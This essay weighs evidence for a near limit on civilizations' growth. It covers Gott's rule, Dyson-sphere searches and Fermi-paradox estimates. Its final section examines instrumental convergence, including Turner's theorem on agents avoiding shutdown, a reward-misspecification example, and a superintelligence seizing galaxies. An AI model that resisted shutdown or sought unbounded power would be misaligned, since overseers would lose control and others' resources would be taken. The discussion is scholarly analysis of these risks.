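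Gott also applied the formula to humanity. For a species about 200,000 years old, it gives a total lifetime of 0.2 million to 8 million years, the range stated in the abstract of *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. He then argued that we are unlikely to colonize the Galaxy. If most intelligent species colonized their galaxies, a randomly chosen intelligent being would probably be a colonist. We live on the planet where our species evolved, so most species probably stay on theirs. The newsletter Science Frontiers quotes his prediction that we should not expect a civilization with a Dyson sphere in our Galaxy or a Type III civilization within the observable horizon.

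Gott did not think that colonizing the Galaxy was beyond our abilities. His explanation was that living things "usually do not live up to their maximum potential". His argument therefore does not support an upper limit near us.

### Does Gott's rule work?

The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that Gott's rule is partly right but cannot predict the future of everything. For example, it gives a fifteen-year-old dog a 50% chance of living to thirty, which anyone who knows dogs would reject.

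The rule goes wrong because the random timing of an observation is not enough to produce it. If something lasts for a total time T, the chance of catching it at any particular age is proportional to 1/T. To turn this into a prediction, we also need a prior for T, written w(T). After we learn that the thing has reached age t, our belief in each possible total longer than t is proportional to

w(T) / T

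Gott's rule follows if w(T) is proportional to 1/T, which means that every order of magnitude of duration is equally likely beforehand. The belief in each total is then proportional to 1/T², and the chance that the future is more than Y times as long as the past is

1 / (1 + Y)

With Y equal to 39, this is 1/40, or 2.5%, as in Gott's interval. The prior is wrong for dogs because we know how long they live. It is more reasonable for industrial civilizations, since we know of only one and have not seen how long it lasts. But then the wide interval mainly reflects our ignorance.

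Gott defends the rule by testing its predictions for the 313 world leaders who were in power on 27 May 1993, when his first paper appeared. *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (2007) reports that the 95% intervals had proved correct for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided.

This result shows that the rule works well on average for leaders observed on an arbitrary date, but it can still be badly wrong for a particular leader. For someone who took office the day before, the rule gives a 97.5% chance of leaving within 39 days, although few leaders leave so soon. This error hardly affects the average, because few of the 313 leaders were so new. Gott also assumed that none of those still in office would serve beyond the age of 100, which relies on knowledge of human lifespans that his formula does not include. The future of industrial growth is a single case, so good average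 results give little reason to trust the rule there.

Gott limits the rule to observations that don't happen at special moments. At a wedding, for example, the rule would predict that the marriage will probably end within hours, but the guests are there because the marriage has just begun. The restriction might also exclude humanity's present situation. People started asking how long industrial growth could last, and where the upper limit lies, soon after that growth began, so they may be asking at an early stage rather than at a random time.

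### Why one principle gives opposite answers

At 2% a year, humanity's capacity grows tenfold in 116 years. By Gott's rule, the chance that 250 years of growth will end within that time is 1 − 1/(1 + 116/250), or 32%, far higher than the 1 in 76 chance of a limit within a factor of ten. Growth could end in a collapse as well as at a limit, which explains part of the gap, but the calculations also start from different priors. At a steady growth rate, a prior spread evenly over 76 orders of magnitude of capacity is also spread evenly over the next 8,800 years. Gott's prior is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude of the total duration, and he then allows for the greater chance of catching a short process at an early age. Both calculations assume that we are not special, but Gott's applies this to our place in time and the other applies it to the limit's place on a scale.

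Scientists who argue about life also treat different parts of the Earth's history as typical. Life appeared early, and Lacki notes that some researchers take this as evidence that life is common in the universe. But intelligence took nearly the Earth's whole habitable lifetime to evolve, and the physicist Brandon Carter took this as evidence that intelligence normally takes much longer to evolve and is very rare.

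*The Copernican Principle Rules Out BLC1 as a Technological Radio Signal* (2021) applies the same principle to a candidate signal from the direction of Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Humans have used radio for about a century, which is one part in 45 million of the Earth's age. If that fraction is typical, very few planets are transmitting at any moment, and the nearest star system is very unlikely to contain one of them. The paper concludes that an artificial signal would violate the Copernican principle by about eight orders of magnitude, unless life in the two systems had a common origin. The argument from planetary ages leads to many civilizations billions of years older than ours because it takes the age of a planet as typical and assumes that civilizations survive. The radio argument uses the time humans have transmitted so far, which might be only the beginning of a much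 longer period.

### Civilizations or observers?

The group among which we assume ourselves to be typical is called the reference class, and the result can depend on whether it consists of civilizations or of the individuals in them. Ćirković describes a puzzle by the physicist Ken Olum that shows how much this matters. Suppose that 99% of civilizations are about as large as ours, with 10¹⁰ observers each, and that the other 1% have spread through their galaxies and have 10¹⁹ each. A randomly chosen civilization has a 99% chance of being small. But the large civilizations contain almost all the observers, so a randomly chosen observer has only about one chance in ten million of living in a small one. (Ćirković gives one in 100 million, but these numbers imply the higher chance.)

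Gott also concludes that humanity probably has a larger population than the median intelligent species, because he counts observers, and more observers belong to populous species than to small ones.

The choice can reverse the conclusion about an upper limit. Suppose that either a near limit keeps all civilizations small, or a distant limit allows 1% of them to become large, as in Olum's puzzle. We start with odds of 75 to 1 for the distant limit, as in the calculation over 76 orders of magnitude, and then take into account that our civilization is small.

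| How we count ourselves | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|
| As a random civilization | 74 to 1 for the distant limit |
| As a random observer | About 135,000 to 1 for the near limit |
| As a random observer, after favouring hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply | 74 to 1 for the distant limit |

The last row uses an assumption that some philosophers make to avoid such drastic conclusions. They argue that if one hypothesis implies ten million times as many observers as another, it also gives us ten million times as many chances to exist. This cancels the effect of choosing an observer at random. But the story of the "presumptuous philosopher" illustrates an awkward consequence of this assumption. He is almost certain that whichever theory of the universe implies the most observers is correct, and sees no need to wait for an experiment.

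Olum treated the mismatch between the prediction and our small civilization as a sign that something was wrong, and Ćirković thinks Olum's reasoning has several flaws. Another weakness is that the calculation of odds supports a near limit only if some civilizations would become enormous under a distant one. If Gott is right that intelligent species rarely use their full potential, civilizations could stay small under a distant limit too, and we could infer almost nothing about the limit from our small size.

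### Someone has to be early

Observers can exist only in certain places and times, and the Copernican principle has to take account of this. A typical observer is therefore not in a random place, which, as Ćirković points out, would almost certainly be in the empty space between galaxies. The same applies to history. If a civilization eventually grows to 10¹⁹ people, some of its members must live before the expansion, and those early members will all find themselves in a small civilization.

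In some scenarios, being early is unsurprising. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) supposes that the first civilization to spread through space prevents others from developing. Any civilization that developed undisturbed would therefore find itself first, even if that position seemed special. The paper attributes our position to this selection effect alone, without assuming that the Earth is unusually suitable for life, although its author hopes the hypothesis is wrong.

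Supporters of Gott's argument can accept that early observers must exist and still say that any given observer is unlikely to be one of them, just as a person with one lottery ticket should not expect to win even though somebody must. The disagreement is about whether later observers belong in the reference class. People who live long after an expansion know that it happened, so unlike us, they don't wonder whether it will. If the class includes only observers who don't yet know how far their civilization can go, all of them are early, and our early position is no evidence of a near limit. But a class chosen so narrowly makes us typical by definition. Philosophers have no widely accepted rule for choosing the class, so confidence in a near or a distant limit has to come from other evidence.

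## What the absence of visible large-scale engineering shows

If the upper limit is high and other civilizations are common, some of them should have built structures large enough to see from Earth. Nobody has found any. The failure to find them is evidence for a low limit only if other civilizations exist and astronomers would have noticed such structures.

### Why large civilizations should glow

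The starlight that a civilization collects ends up as waste heat, so the collectors warm up until they radiate as much energy as they absorb. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) bases a search strategy on this balance, because most of the heat should leave as mid-infrared light. An object at a temperature of T kelvin radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 2,900/T micrometres. The Sun's surface, at 5,800 kelvin, is therefore brightest in visible light, at 0.5 micrometres, while collectors at 300 kelvin would be brightest in the mid-infrared, at about 10 micrometres.

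Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, describe a partial Dyson swarm by its temperature and its covering factor γ, the share of the starlight that it absorbs. If the star's luminosity is L, a distant observer receives

direct starlight = (1 − γ)L

waste heat = γL

When γ is 0.5, the star looks half as bright as it otherwise would and has an equally strong infrared glow. The same equations describe a thin disc of warm dust, so an infrared glow is not enough to identify a swarm.

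### Searches of whole galaxies

The largest search for galaxy-wide civilizations, called Ĝ (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies), used WISE, a space telescope launched in 2009 that was about 1,000 times as sensitive as its predecessor, IRAS. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2015) examines the reddest of about 100,000 galaxies that appeared as more than points of light in WISE images. None seemed to emit more than 85% of its starlight as mid-infrared heat. About 50 emitted enough for a civilization to be using over half of the starlight, but dust warmed by young stars can look the same.

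This is good evidence that civilizations rarely, if ever, take over nearly all the light of a galaxy. It is much weaker evidence against civilizations that use a smaller share. A civilization that used 10% of the Milky Way's light would have a K of 3.06, above the threshold for Type III, but its heat would be hard to tell from that of ordinary dust.

The survey would also miss very cold structures. *Megastructures of type-III civilizations orbiting galaxies* (Osmanov, 2025) considers building so far from a galaxy's centre that the galaxy's radiation is indistinguishable from the microwave background. A complete shell radiating all the Milky Way's power at about 3 kelvin would need a radius of roughly 100,000 light-years. Physics may allow such a shell, but even at one gram per square metre it would have as much mass as six billion Suns.

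### Searches of single stars

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, looks for swarms around individual stars. In 2022 its astronomers used more than 100 million stars to set an upper limit on how common partial swarms could be. For the swarms easiest to detect, the limit was about one star in 100,000. The Galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so this would still allow about a million swarms.

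In 2024, Suazo and colleagues searched for individual candidates among 5 million stars within about 1,000 light-years. They compared each star's brightness in visible and infrared light with models of swarms at 100 to 700 kelvin that covered at least a tenth of the star. The number of stars fell at each stage of the search:

| Stage | Stars remaining |
|---|---|
| Initial sample | About 5 million |
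| Detected by WISE at both 12 and 22 micrometres | About 320,000 |
| Good match to a swarm model | 11,243 |
| Not inside a dusty nebula | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, variability or other problems | 5,137 |
| Clear infrared signal | 368 |
| No visible contamination | 7 |

All seven candidates, A to G, were M dwarfs. In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined these stars and three weaker candidates, H, I and J. They found that the original seven were ordinary mature stars, with nothing in their visible light to explain their excess infrared.

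The most likely explanation was that distant galaxies lay almost directly behind the stars. At 12 micrometres, WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reported radio sources close to A, B and G, although M dwarfs rarely emit detectable radio waves. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the infrared light came from each star's exact position.

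In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope to examine candidates D and E. A galaxy billions of light-years behind each star appeared about one arcsecond from it. A swarm at the expected temperature would have appeared less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, far too small to appear as a separate object. At 15 micrometres, D's star supplied only about 2% of the light.

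| Candidate | Evidence of a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D, E | Galaxy seen directly with the Webb telescope |
| G | Sharp radio images of an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star |
| B, C | Strong evidence from archival images |
| A | Suggestive evidence from a radio source |
| F, H, J | Marginal evidence |
| I | None so far |

Candidate D had passed the position test, so a star without obvious contamination can still have a galaxy behind it. Suazo and colleagues had expected only about two such alignments because they applied their contamination rate to the 200,000 stars with clear infrared detections. But some stars may have entered that group only because a galaxy added its light to theirs. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments, which is too high because many of the galaxies would have been visible in ordinary images.

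Ren and colleagues argued in 2024 that hot dust-obscured galaxies, a rare type, could explain all seven candidates. They gave the density of these galaxies as 9 × 10⁻⁶ per square arcsecond, apparently a unit error. The published density of the brighter ones is 0.032 per square degree, or 9 × 10⁻⁶ per square arcminute, which is 3,600 times lower. At that density, fewer than one of the 5 million stars should have such a galaxy almost directly behind it. For the explanation to work, fainter ones would have to be at least 17 times as common as the brighter ones, which Zackrisson and colleagues consider possible. Candidate E's galaxy seems to be a different type, full of newly forming stars, so hot dust-obscured galaxies need not explain every case.

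Even if all the candidates turn out to be galaxies, the search is only a weak test of whether civilizations build swarms. If each of the 100,000 civilizations that Corbet imagines had built one, about five should be among the 5 million stars. A search that detected every swarm would then have less than a 1% chance of finding none, but a search that detected only a fifth of them would have a 37% chance of finding none. This search could easily have missed swarms that were cold, covered little of their star or surrounded a very faint one. It would also have missed a complete shell, because it began with a catalogue of visible stars and the shell would hide its star.

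### How surprising is an empty galaxy?

Many people expect the Galaxy to contain numerous civilizations because of the Drake equation. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the number of suitable planets per star, the chances that life, intelligence and detectable technology arise, and how long a civilization lasts. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that using a single best guess for each factor gives a misleading result, because some factors are almost completely unknown.

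If the Galaxy has ten billion suitable planets, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilization, the expected number of civilizations is ten and the chance of none is only 0.005%. If the chance per planet is instead unknown, with every order of magnitude from 10⁻²⁰ to 1 equally likely, the expected number is more than 200 million, because the Galaxy would be extremely crowded if the chance were high. But the probability that the Galaxy has no civilizations is then about 49%.

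Sandberg defends such wide ranges in an online summary, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. He thinks the rate at which life begins is uncertain by at least 100 orders of magnitude, because life might begin in almost any warm puddle, or it might need a long chain of molecules to come together by luck in exactly the right order. Using their own estimates, the three researchers found a 53% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 30% chance that we are alone in the visible universe. When they used the range of published guesses instead, which they consider too optimistic, the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way was still about 30%.

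They also calculated how various observations should change the chance that there is less than one civilization per galaxy, starting from 52%:

| Observation | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| No civilization found around 1,000 stars | 53% |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 57% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in the Ĝ survey | 66% |
| The Milky Way does not appear to be settled | 99.6% |

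The calculation for the Ĝ survey assumes that half of all civilizations want to rebuild their galaxy and that 1% of those succeed. The 1% figure relies on an argument, made by both Tipler and the astronomer Michael Hart, that settlers have had ample time to fill the Galaxy. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, accept that there has been enough time but object that people have barely looked for alien probes in the Solar System and that artefacts more than about 4 million years old would probably not survive on Earth.

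The last figure also assumes that civilizations can settle the Galaxy. If a near limit kept them all at home, an unsettled galaxy would be no evidence of how many there were. The 99.6% is therefore not independent evidence against a near limit.

Critics often object that the ranges in the model are themselves guesses. Sandberg accepts the label "armchair astrobiology" but replies that using a single number hides the uncertainty without removing it. Others object that the factors may depend on one another, although the researchers' own tests suggest that this would not change the main conclusion. The width of the ranges does matter. A discovery that life had begun independently on Mars, for example, would rule out many of the smallest values and make an empty galaxy much harder to explain.

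### How far silence favours a near limit

A small example can show how much the silence should change someone's mind. Suppose that a person gives a 20% chance to a limit so near that no civilization could build anything visible from afar, and an 80% chance to a distant limit. (A prior spread evenly over Gurses's 76 orders of magnitude gives similar odds. About 17% of it covers limits that would keep a civilization below the Sun's output at humanity's present energy per operation.)

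Let q be the chance that civilizations are too rare for any to be within view, whatever the limit. If civilizations are common and the limit is distant, assume for now that we would certainly see their work. Silence is then certain under a near limit and has probability q under a distant one. Bayes's rule gives the new odds for a near limit:

0.20 / (0.80 × q)

With q at 53%, the odds of a near limit are 0.47 to 1, so its probability rises from 20% to 32%. Silence can multiply the odds by at most 1/q, which is large only if one is confident that civilizations are common.

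Even under a distant limit, common civilizations might stay out of sight for other reasons. If the probability of this is r, the probability of seeing no large-scale engineering under such a limit rises from q to q + (1 − q)r.

| Chance that civilizations are too rare (q) | Chance of a near limit, if nothing else could hide them | The same, with a 30% chance of another reason (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 45% |
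| 30% | 45% | 33% |
| 53% | 32% | 27% |
| 90% | 22% | 21% |

The absence of visible large-scale engineering is stronger evidence that civilizations are rare than that the limit is near. If q is 53% and nothing else explains the absence, the chance that civilizations are rare rises to 85%. The chance that civilizations are common and the limit is near, as Corbet's theory requires, rises only from 9% to 15%.

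The example overstates the evidence for a near limit because it assumes that astronomers would have noticed any large structures, when the star surveys could have missed many. Different starting beliefs would change the exact numbers, but anyone who thinks that the Galaxy may well be empty should still learn little about the upper limit from the absence of visible structures.

### Early extinction and quiet civilizations

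Civilizations might be common but short-lived. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate how short their lives would have to be. They assume a million Earth-like planets, each able to support life for 5 billion years. If a share f of these planets produces one technological civilization that lasts L years, the number that exist at any time is

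N = 1,000,000 × f × L / 5,000,000,000 = fL / 5,000

If every such planet eventually produces a civilization (f = 1), N stays at or below 1 only if civilizations last no more than 5,000 years on average. If one planet in a thousand does, the limit on their average lifetime is 5 million years.

The shorter figure depends on Rahvar and Rouhani's assumption that evolution always leads to intelligence eventually, and Sandberg and colleagues warn against this kind of certainty. N could also be greater than 1 despite the silence. Rahvar and Rouhani say that several civilizations could exist at once and fail to find each other if they lasted less than about 100,000 years. Swarms might also outlast their builders, although without maintenance their parts would eventually collide or drift apart.

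Other civilizations might survive but remain hard to see because they use energy very efficiently, turn inward or wait for a colder universe. A civilization with a K of 1.5 would use more than fifty million times as much power as humanity, but only about 0.0003% of the output of a star like the Sun. That is far below the tenth of a star's light that Project Hephaistos looked for.

If even a few civilizations are exceptions, their fate or choices can't explain the absence of visible large-scale engineering. A limit set by physics would allow no exceptions, but this advantage matters only if there are many civilizations.

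### Expansion that has not reached us

Civilizations might also be expanding rapidly but be too far away to see. Hanson and colleagues develop this idea in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call civilizations "loud" if they expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy, and "quiet" otherwise.

Hanson and colleagues start from the possibility that humanity appeared unusually early. If intelligent life requires n very unlikely steps in sequence, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has about a million times the chance, provided both chances remain small. The smallest stars shine for trillions of years, so most intelligent life should appear around them in the distant future. Under most of their assumptions,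 Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would arise after today.

Loud civilizations, which expand and visibly change the regions they occupy, may set a deadline for the evolution of other intelligent species. Once they had filled the universe, no new species could evolve in an empty region. Any species that sees an empty sky, as we do, would therefore have to live before that deadline.

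We would not see the loud civilizations coming until shortly before they arrived. If one begins at a distance d and expands at a speed v, its first light reaches us after a time d/c and its settlers after d/v. Ignoring the expansion of space, we could see it for

d/v − d/c

before it arrived. A civilization that began a billion light-years away would be visible for a billion years if it expanded at half the speed of light. At 90% of the speed of light, it would be visible for 111 million years, and at 99% for only 10 million. Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, even though we see none of them.

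If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, the rarity of loud ones also limits the number of quiet ones. For example, if one quiet civilization in 100 became loud, there would be about 100 quiet ones for every loud one, spread over an enormous number of galaxies. Hanson and colleagues estimate that for the Milky Way ever to have had even one other quiet civilization, only about one in 10,000 could become loud.

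In the model, an empty sky is compatible with a very distant upper limit, but the model is weak evidence that such a limit exists. Hanson and colleagues infer a high speed of expansion partly from our seeing no one, so the empty sky cannot also count as a successful prediction. Their case that we are early relies heavily on planets around small, long-lived stars, and those planets may be unsuitable for complex life. It also treats us as typical of a chosen group of observers, and choosing that reference class is difficult.

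*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the assumption that expanding civilizations are easy to see. Self-running machines might spread through a galaxy without using much of its light. If so, the absence of visible large-scale engineering would be evidence against conspicuous Type III civilizations but not against expansion itself, and expansion could be slower than Hanson and colleagues suppose.

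### What would count against a near limit

Corbet names three discoveries that would disprove his theory: a Dyson sphere or other large-scale engineering, an alien beacon, or an alien artefact in the Solar System. He predicts that no candidate Dyson sphere will be confirmed. He also expects a natural explanation for KIC 8462852, a star whose light dims deeply and irregularly. The Webb observations of D and E agree with his prediction, but they would be just as unsurprising if civilizations were rare.

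A confirmed Dyson sphere would be the clearest evidence. Confirmation would require showing that the heat came from the star's own position, with no sign of a background galaxy, and that dust was an unlikely source. A group of neighbouring stars with the same unexplained glow would be even more persuasive, because it would suggest that a civilization had spread from one to the next. Telescopes proposed for the 2030s could help. One of them, GREX-PLUS, would resolve details of 1 to 2 arcseconds at wavelengths of 5 to 8 micrometres, although that is barely sharp enough to separate D and E from their background galaxies.

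A beacon or an artefact would be weaker evidence about the upper limit. Corbet says radio telescopes might detect a planetary radar like humanity's from thousands of light-years away, so a beacon might not need much power. His plateau already includes self-replicating probes. Finding a probe here would contradict his view that civilizations soon stop exploring, but it would not show that technology can go far beyond the plateau.

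Humans could also disprove a limit close to their current abilities without finding other intelligent beings. If machines in space built solar collectors from asteroids or Mercury, and the collectors supplied 1% of the Sun's output, humanity would have about 200 billion times as much power as it uses now.

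## Whether powerful agents would and could expand without bound

No law of physics forbids people from dismantling Mercury to collect sunlight, but they would do it only if they wanted far more power than they use now. An agent is anything that acts to achieve goals, whether a person, a civilization or a machine. To take over a galaxy, an agent would need both the ability and the desire, and it could have one without the other.

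Expanding "without bound" can mean acquiring infinite resources or taking everything within reach. The first is impossible if dark energy stays constant, but no known law prevents one agent from taking all of the roughly 20 billion galaxies it could reach, including any that are inhabited.

### Why many goals reward resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different final goals (things they value for their own sake) would seek some of the same means. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. For example, agents that wanted to prove theorems, protect forests or make paperclips could all use more energy and materials, and would usually achieve more by surviving.

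People often want wealth for status, but Bostrom thinks a machine without rivals would have other reasons to acquire more than a modest amount. An agent with mature technology could turn almost any matter into something it valued, such as faster computers, additional minds, backups or defences. One self-copying probe could begin settling much of the reachable universe, so even small benefits could justify launching it. Bostrom thinks that even an agent that cared only about its home planet might gather distant resources to defend it and to calculate how best to run it.

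Bostrom's argument predicts expansion only for some goals in some situations. His claim that expansion would take few resources assumes that nobody else lives where the probes arrive. An agent might also decline to develop a technology such as the probe because it had no use for it, cared little about the distant future, had promised not to build it, or had a final goal that forbade it. Bostrom makes his strongest claim about self-improvement for an agent that has "fairly unbounded" goals and could become the first superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human.

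### Useful at what price?

An agent may find something useful and still refuse to do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for most goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Many statements of instrumental convergence support only the first claim, but warnings of catastrophe depend on the third.

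Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere. An expanding agent with such a concern might take empty galaxies and leave inhabited ones alone.

The usual reply is that machines might lack these scruples because training can produce goals that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks they are too small, and the systems too simple, to support a prediction of catastrophe. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research.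 It answered no and gave moral reasons.

That answer is weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do. It shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan, but an agent could understand what people value without being motivated by it. The experiment with the keys is also weak evidence about a system trained on most of human knowledge, because it tested a small program in a game.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether AI systems have a single overriding goal. Language models choose their answers partly at random from plausible continuations, guided by the conversation so far. This is a good reason to doubt that present chatbots maximize one quantity, but a weaker reason to doubt that future systems will, since engineers could build an agent around a fixed objective if they thought it would be useful.

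### Counting goals

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), defines power as the value an agent could expect to achieve, averaged over the goals it might have. Suppose that each possible final outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, and that the agent can choose the best outcome still open to it. With n outcomes available, the best one is worth on average

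n / (n + 1)

Suppose an agent can either allow itself to be shut down, which leaves one outcome, or enter a room with three other possible outcomes. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, shutdown is worth 0.50 on average and the best outcome in the room is worth 0.75. The agent's favourite of the four outcomes is in the room three times out of four, so under most goals the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

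Thorstad objects that the result depends on how outcomes are counted. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, it contains the agent's favourite ten times out of thirteen, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. Someone could reply that a sensible agent would see the ten states as nearly the same, but then counting states no longer shows what most agents would do.

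The formula also shows that the preference for more options can be weak. An agent with 99 outcomes available can expect a value of 0.99 out of a possible 1, so all the other outcomes in the universe could add no more than 0.01. Whether the agent would expand for such a small gain depends on the drawbacks of expanding and on what else it values.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a more sceptical conclusion by imagining an agent with random desires. He finds that such an agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later, but he finds no general tendency to acquire resources. He also proves that, under his assumptions, random desires are as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse.

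This last result is compatible with a strong tendency to gather resources. Suppose an agent has ten plans, nine of which begin with gathering resources. Even if each of any two plans is equally likely to be ranked above the other, there is a 90% chance that the best plan is one of the nine. But this calculation also depends on how the plans are counted.

A more serious difficulty is Gallow's assumption that how much an agent values one possible world is independent of how much it values another. Real goals are rarely so irregular. Someone who loves forests, for example, will value a world with 1,000 of them almost as much as one with 1,001. In a discussion of his draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asks critics to say which distribution of desires they would use instead. This is a fair request, because the answer determines how many agents will want resources. Most will if most goals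 are to have as much of something as possible, but far fewer will if most goals concern a particular place or relationship.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original thesis. He shows that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power. For example, if one option allows outcomes X and Y and another allows Y and Z, an agent that wants X will choose the first and an agent that wants Z will choose the second. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, because an option that allows X, Y and Z is at least as good as either of the others whatever the agent wants.

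The words "at least as good" allow for agents that do not expand. An agent gains nothing from absolute power if it can already get its favourite outcome without expanding. Tarsney's result therefore makes expansion most likely for an agent that has no strong rivals and wants something its present resources cannot provide.

### A safe share or a gamble for everything

How an agent values extra resources affects how much it will take and what it will risk. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

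Suppose an agent can keep one galaxy safely or fight for all 20 billion within reach. If it loses, it keeps only one star, about one hundred-billionth of a galaxy. Let R be the number of galaxies it ends up with and p its chance of winning.

If its utility is linear, so that U = R, one galaxy is worth 1 and all of them are worth 20 billion. Ignoring the single star, it should fight if

p × 20,000,000,000 > 1

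Any chance better than 1 in 20 billion is enough.

If its utility is logarithmic, so that U = log₁₀ R, one galaxy is worth 0, all of them are worth 10.3 and one star is worth −11. It should fight if

10.3p − 11(1 − p) > 0

This requires a chance of winning above 52%. If losing would leave it with nothing, it should never fight, because the logarithm falls without limit as R approaches zero.

| Utility from R galaxies | Chance of winning needed to fight | Takes more if it is free and safe? |
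|---|---|---|
| R | 1 in 20 billion | Yes |
| log₁₀ R | 52% | Yes |
| R / (1 + R), which never exceeds 1 | 50% | Yes |
| R up to one galaxy, with no gain beyond that | Never worthwhile | No |

The logarithmic agent is cautious, but it would also take everything if expansion had no drawbacks or risks, because each doubling of its resources adds the same 0.3 units of utility. Drawbacks would stop it much sooner than the linear agent. If acquiring each extra galaxy also subtracted 0.001 units of utility, it would stop at about 434 galaxies, where the gain from another would no longer exceed that loss.

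An agent with a modest goal might still expand as a precaution. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more probable, an agent that only wants to preserve one museum has a reason to gather resources until nothing could threaten the museum. But if the museum is already 99.99% safe, controlling every galaxy in the universe could add only 0.01 percentage points, and a small drawback or a mild concern for others would outweigh that.

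People's hopes for the future differ just as much. *What kinds of grand futures are there?* estimates that the Solar System could support at least 10 trillion people, the Milky Way 10²⁹ and the galaxies beyond it 10³⁸. Someone who wanted as many happy lives as possible could therefore achieve a billion times more by expanding beyond the Galaxy, while someone who wanted justice and an idyllic life on Earth would gain almost nothing from it.

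### Efficiency instead of size

Advanced civilizations might prefer to do more with what they already have. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, assume that such civilizations mainly want to process information efficiently. Erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder place, so they expect civilizations to move to the edge of the Galaxy, where there is less starlight. Far from the centre, starlight weakens with the square of the distance, and the power a body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature T. At a distance D from the centre,

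T⁴ ∝ 1/D², so T ∝ 1/√D

Doubling the distance allows about 41% more erasures per joule, until the microwave background prevents further cooling. The interiors of some gas clouds are also cold, but the clouds last only about a million years. A civilization that moved too far out would run short of matter.

According to the paper's figures, a civilization near the Sun would gain little by leaving the Galaxy. Starlight in this region adds 7 units of radiation energy to the 4 from the microwave background, so a black object far from any single star would settle at about 3.5 kelvin, compared with 2.7 kelvin outside the Galaxy. Leaving would therefore allow only about 29% more erasures per joule, while acquiring a second star like the first would double the total number of erasures. Civilizations closer to the Galaxy's bright centre would gain more by leaving.

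In Vidal's summary, the futurist John Smart argues that technology uses ever less space, time, energy and matter for each task. Civilizations would therefore develop inward and eventually live inside black holes, where nobody could see them. Vidal agrees that black holes would attract intelligent beings, because they could serve as energy sources, telescopes and perhaps extremely powerful computers. But he does not think efficiency makes a civilization small, because humanity has become more efficient while using more energy. He expects efficiency to restrain growth only when energy is scarce.

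Vidal even suggests that some X-ray binaries, in which a dense object pulls gas from a companion star, might be civilizations feeding on stars. Such a civilization would work at the smallest scales while using the power of a whole star. Astronomers can explain these systems as natural objects, so the systems are not evidence for his suggestion, but his point about efficiency does not depend on them. An agent that doubled its efficiency could do twice as much with one star and four times as much with two.

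In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) makes a broader case for staying small. He contrasts an "empire-state", which settles ever more space, with a "city-state", which perfects the use of its own planetary system. He thinks the urge to spread comes from natural selection and would fade once intelligent beings stopped reproducing biologically. They could reshape virtual worlds more easily than physical ones, and explore with tiny probes instead of colonies. They would not have to leave even if their star died, since they could draw energy from the gravity of its remains.

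He adds moral and political reasons. Settlers might destroy life on other planets, and the forces needed to build an empire could be turned against its own citizens. He also argues that colonial expansion has been an exception in human history, although he considers this his weakest argument.

Bostrom's argument does not rely on biological urges, although losing them would remove one motive for expansion. An agent that wanted to solve as many mathematical problems as possible could seek more matter without any desire for children or territory. Selection could also continue among digital minds, because those that made the most copies of themselves would become the most common.

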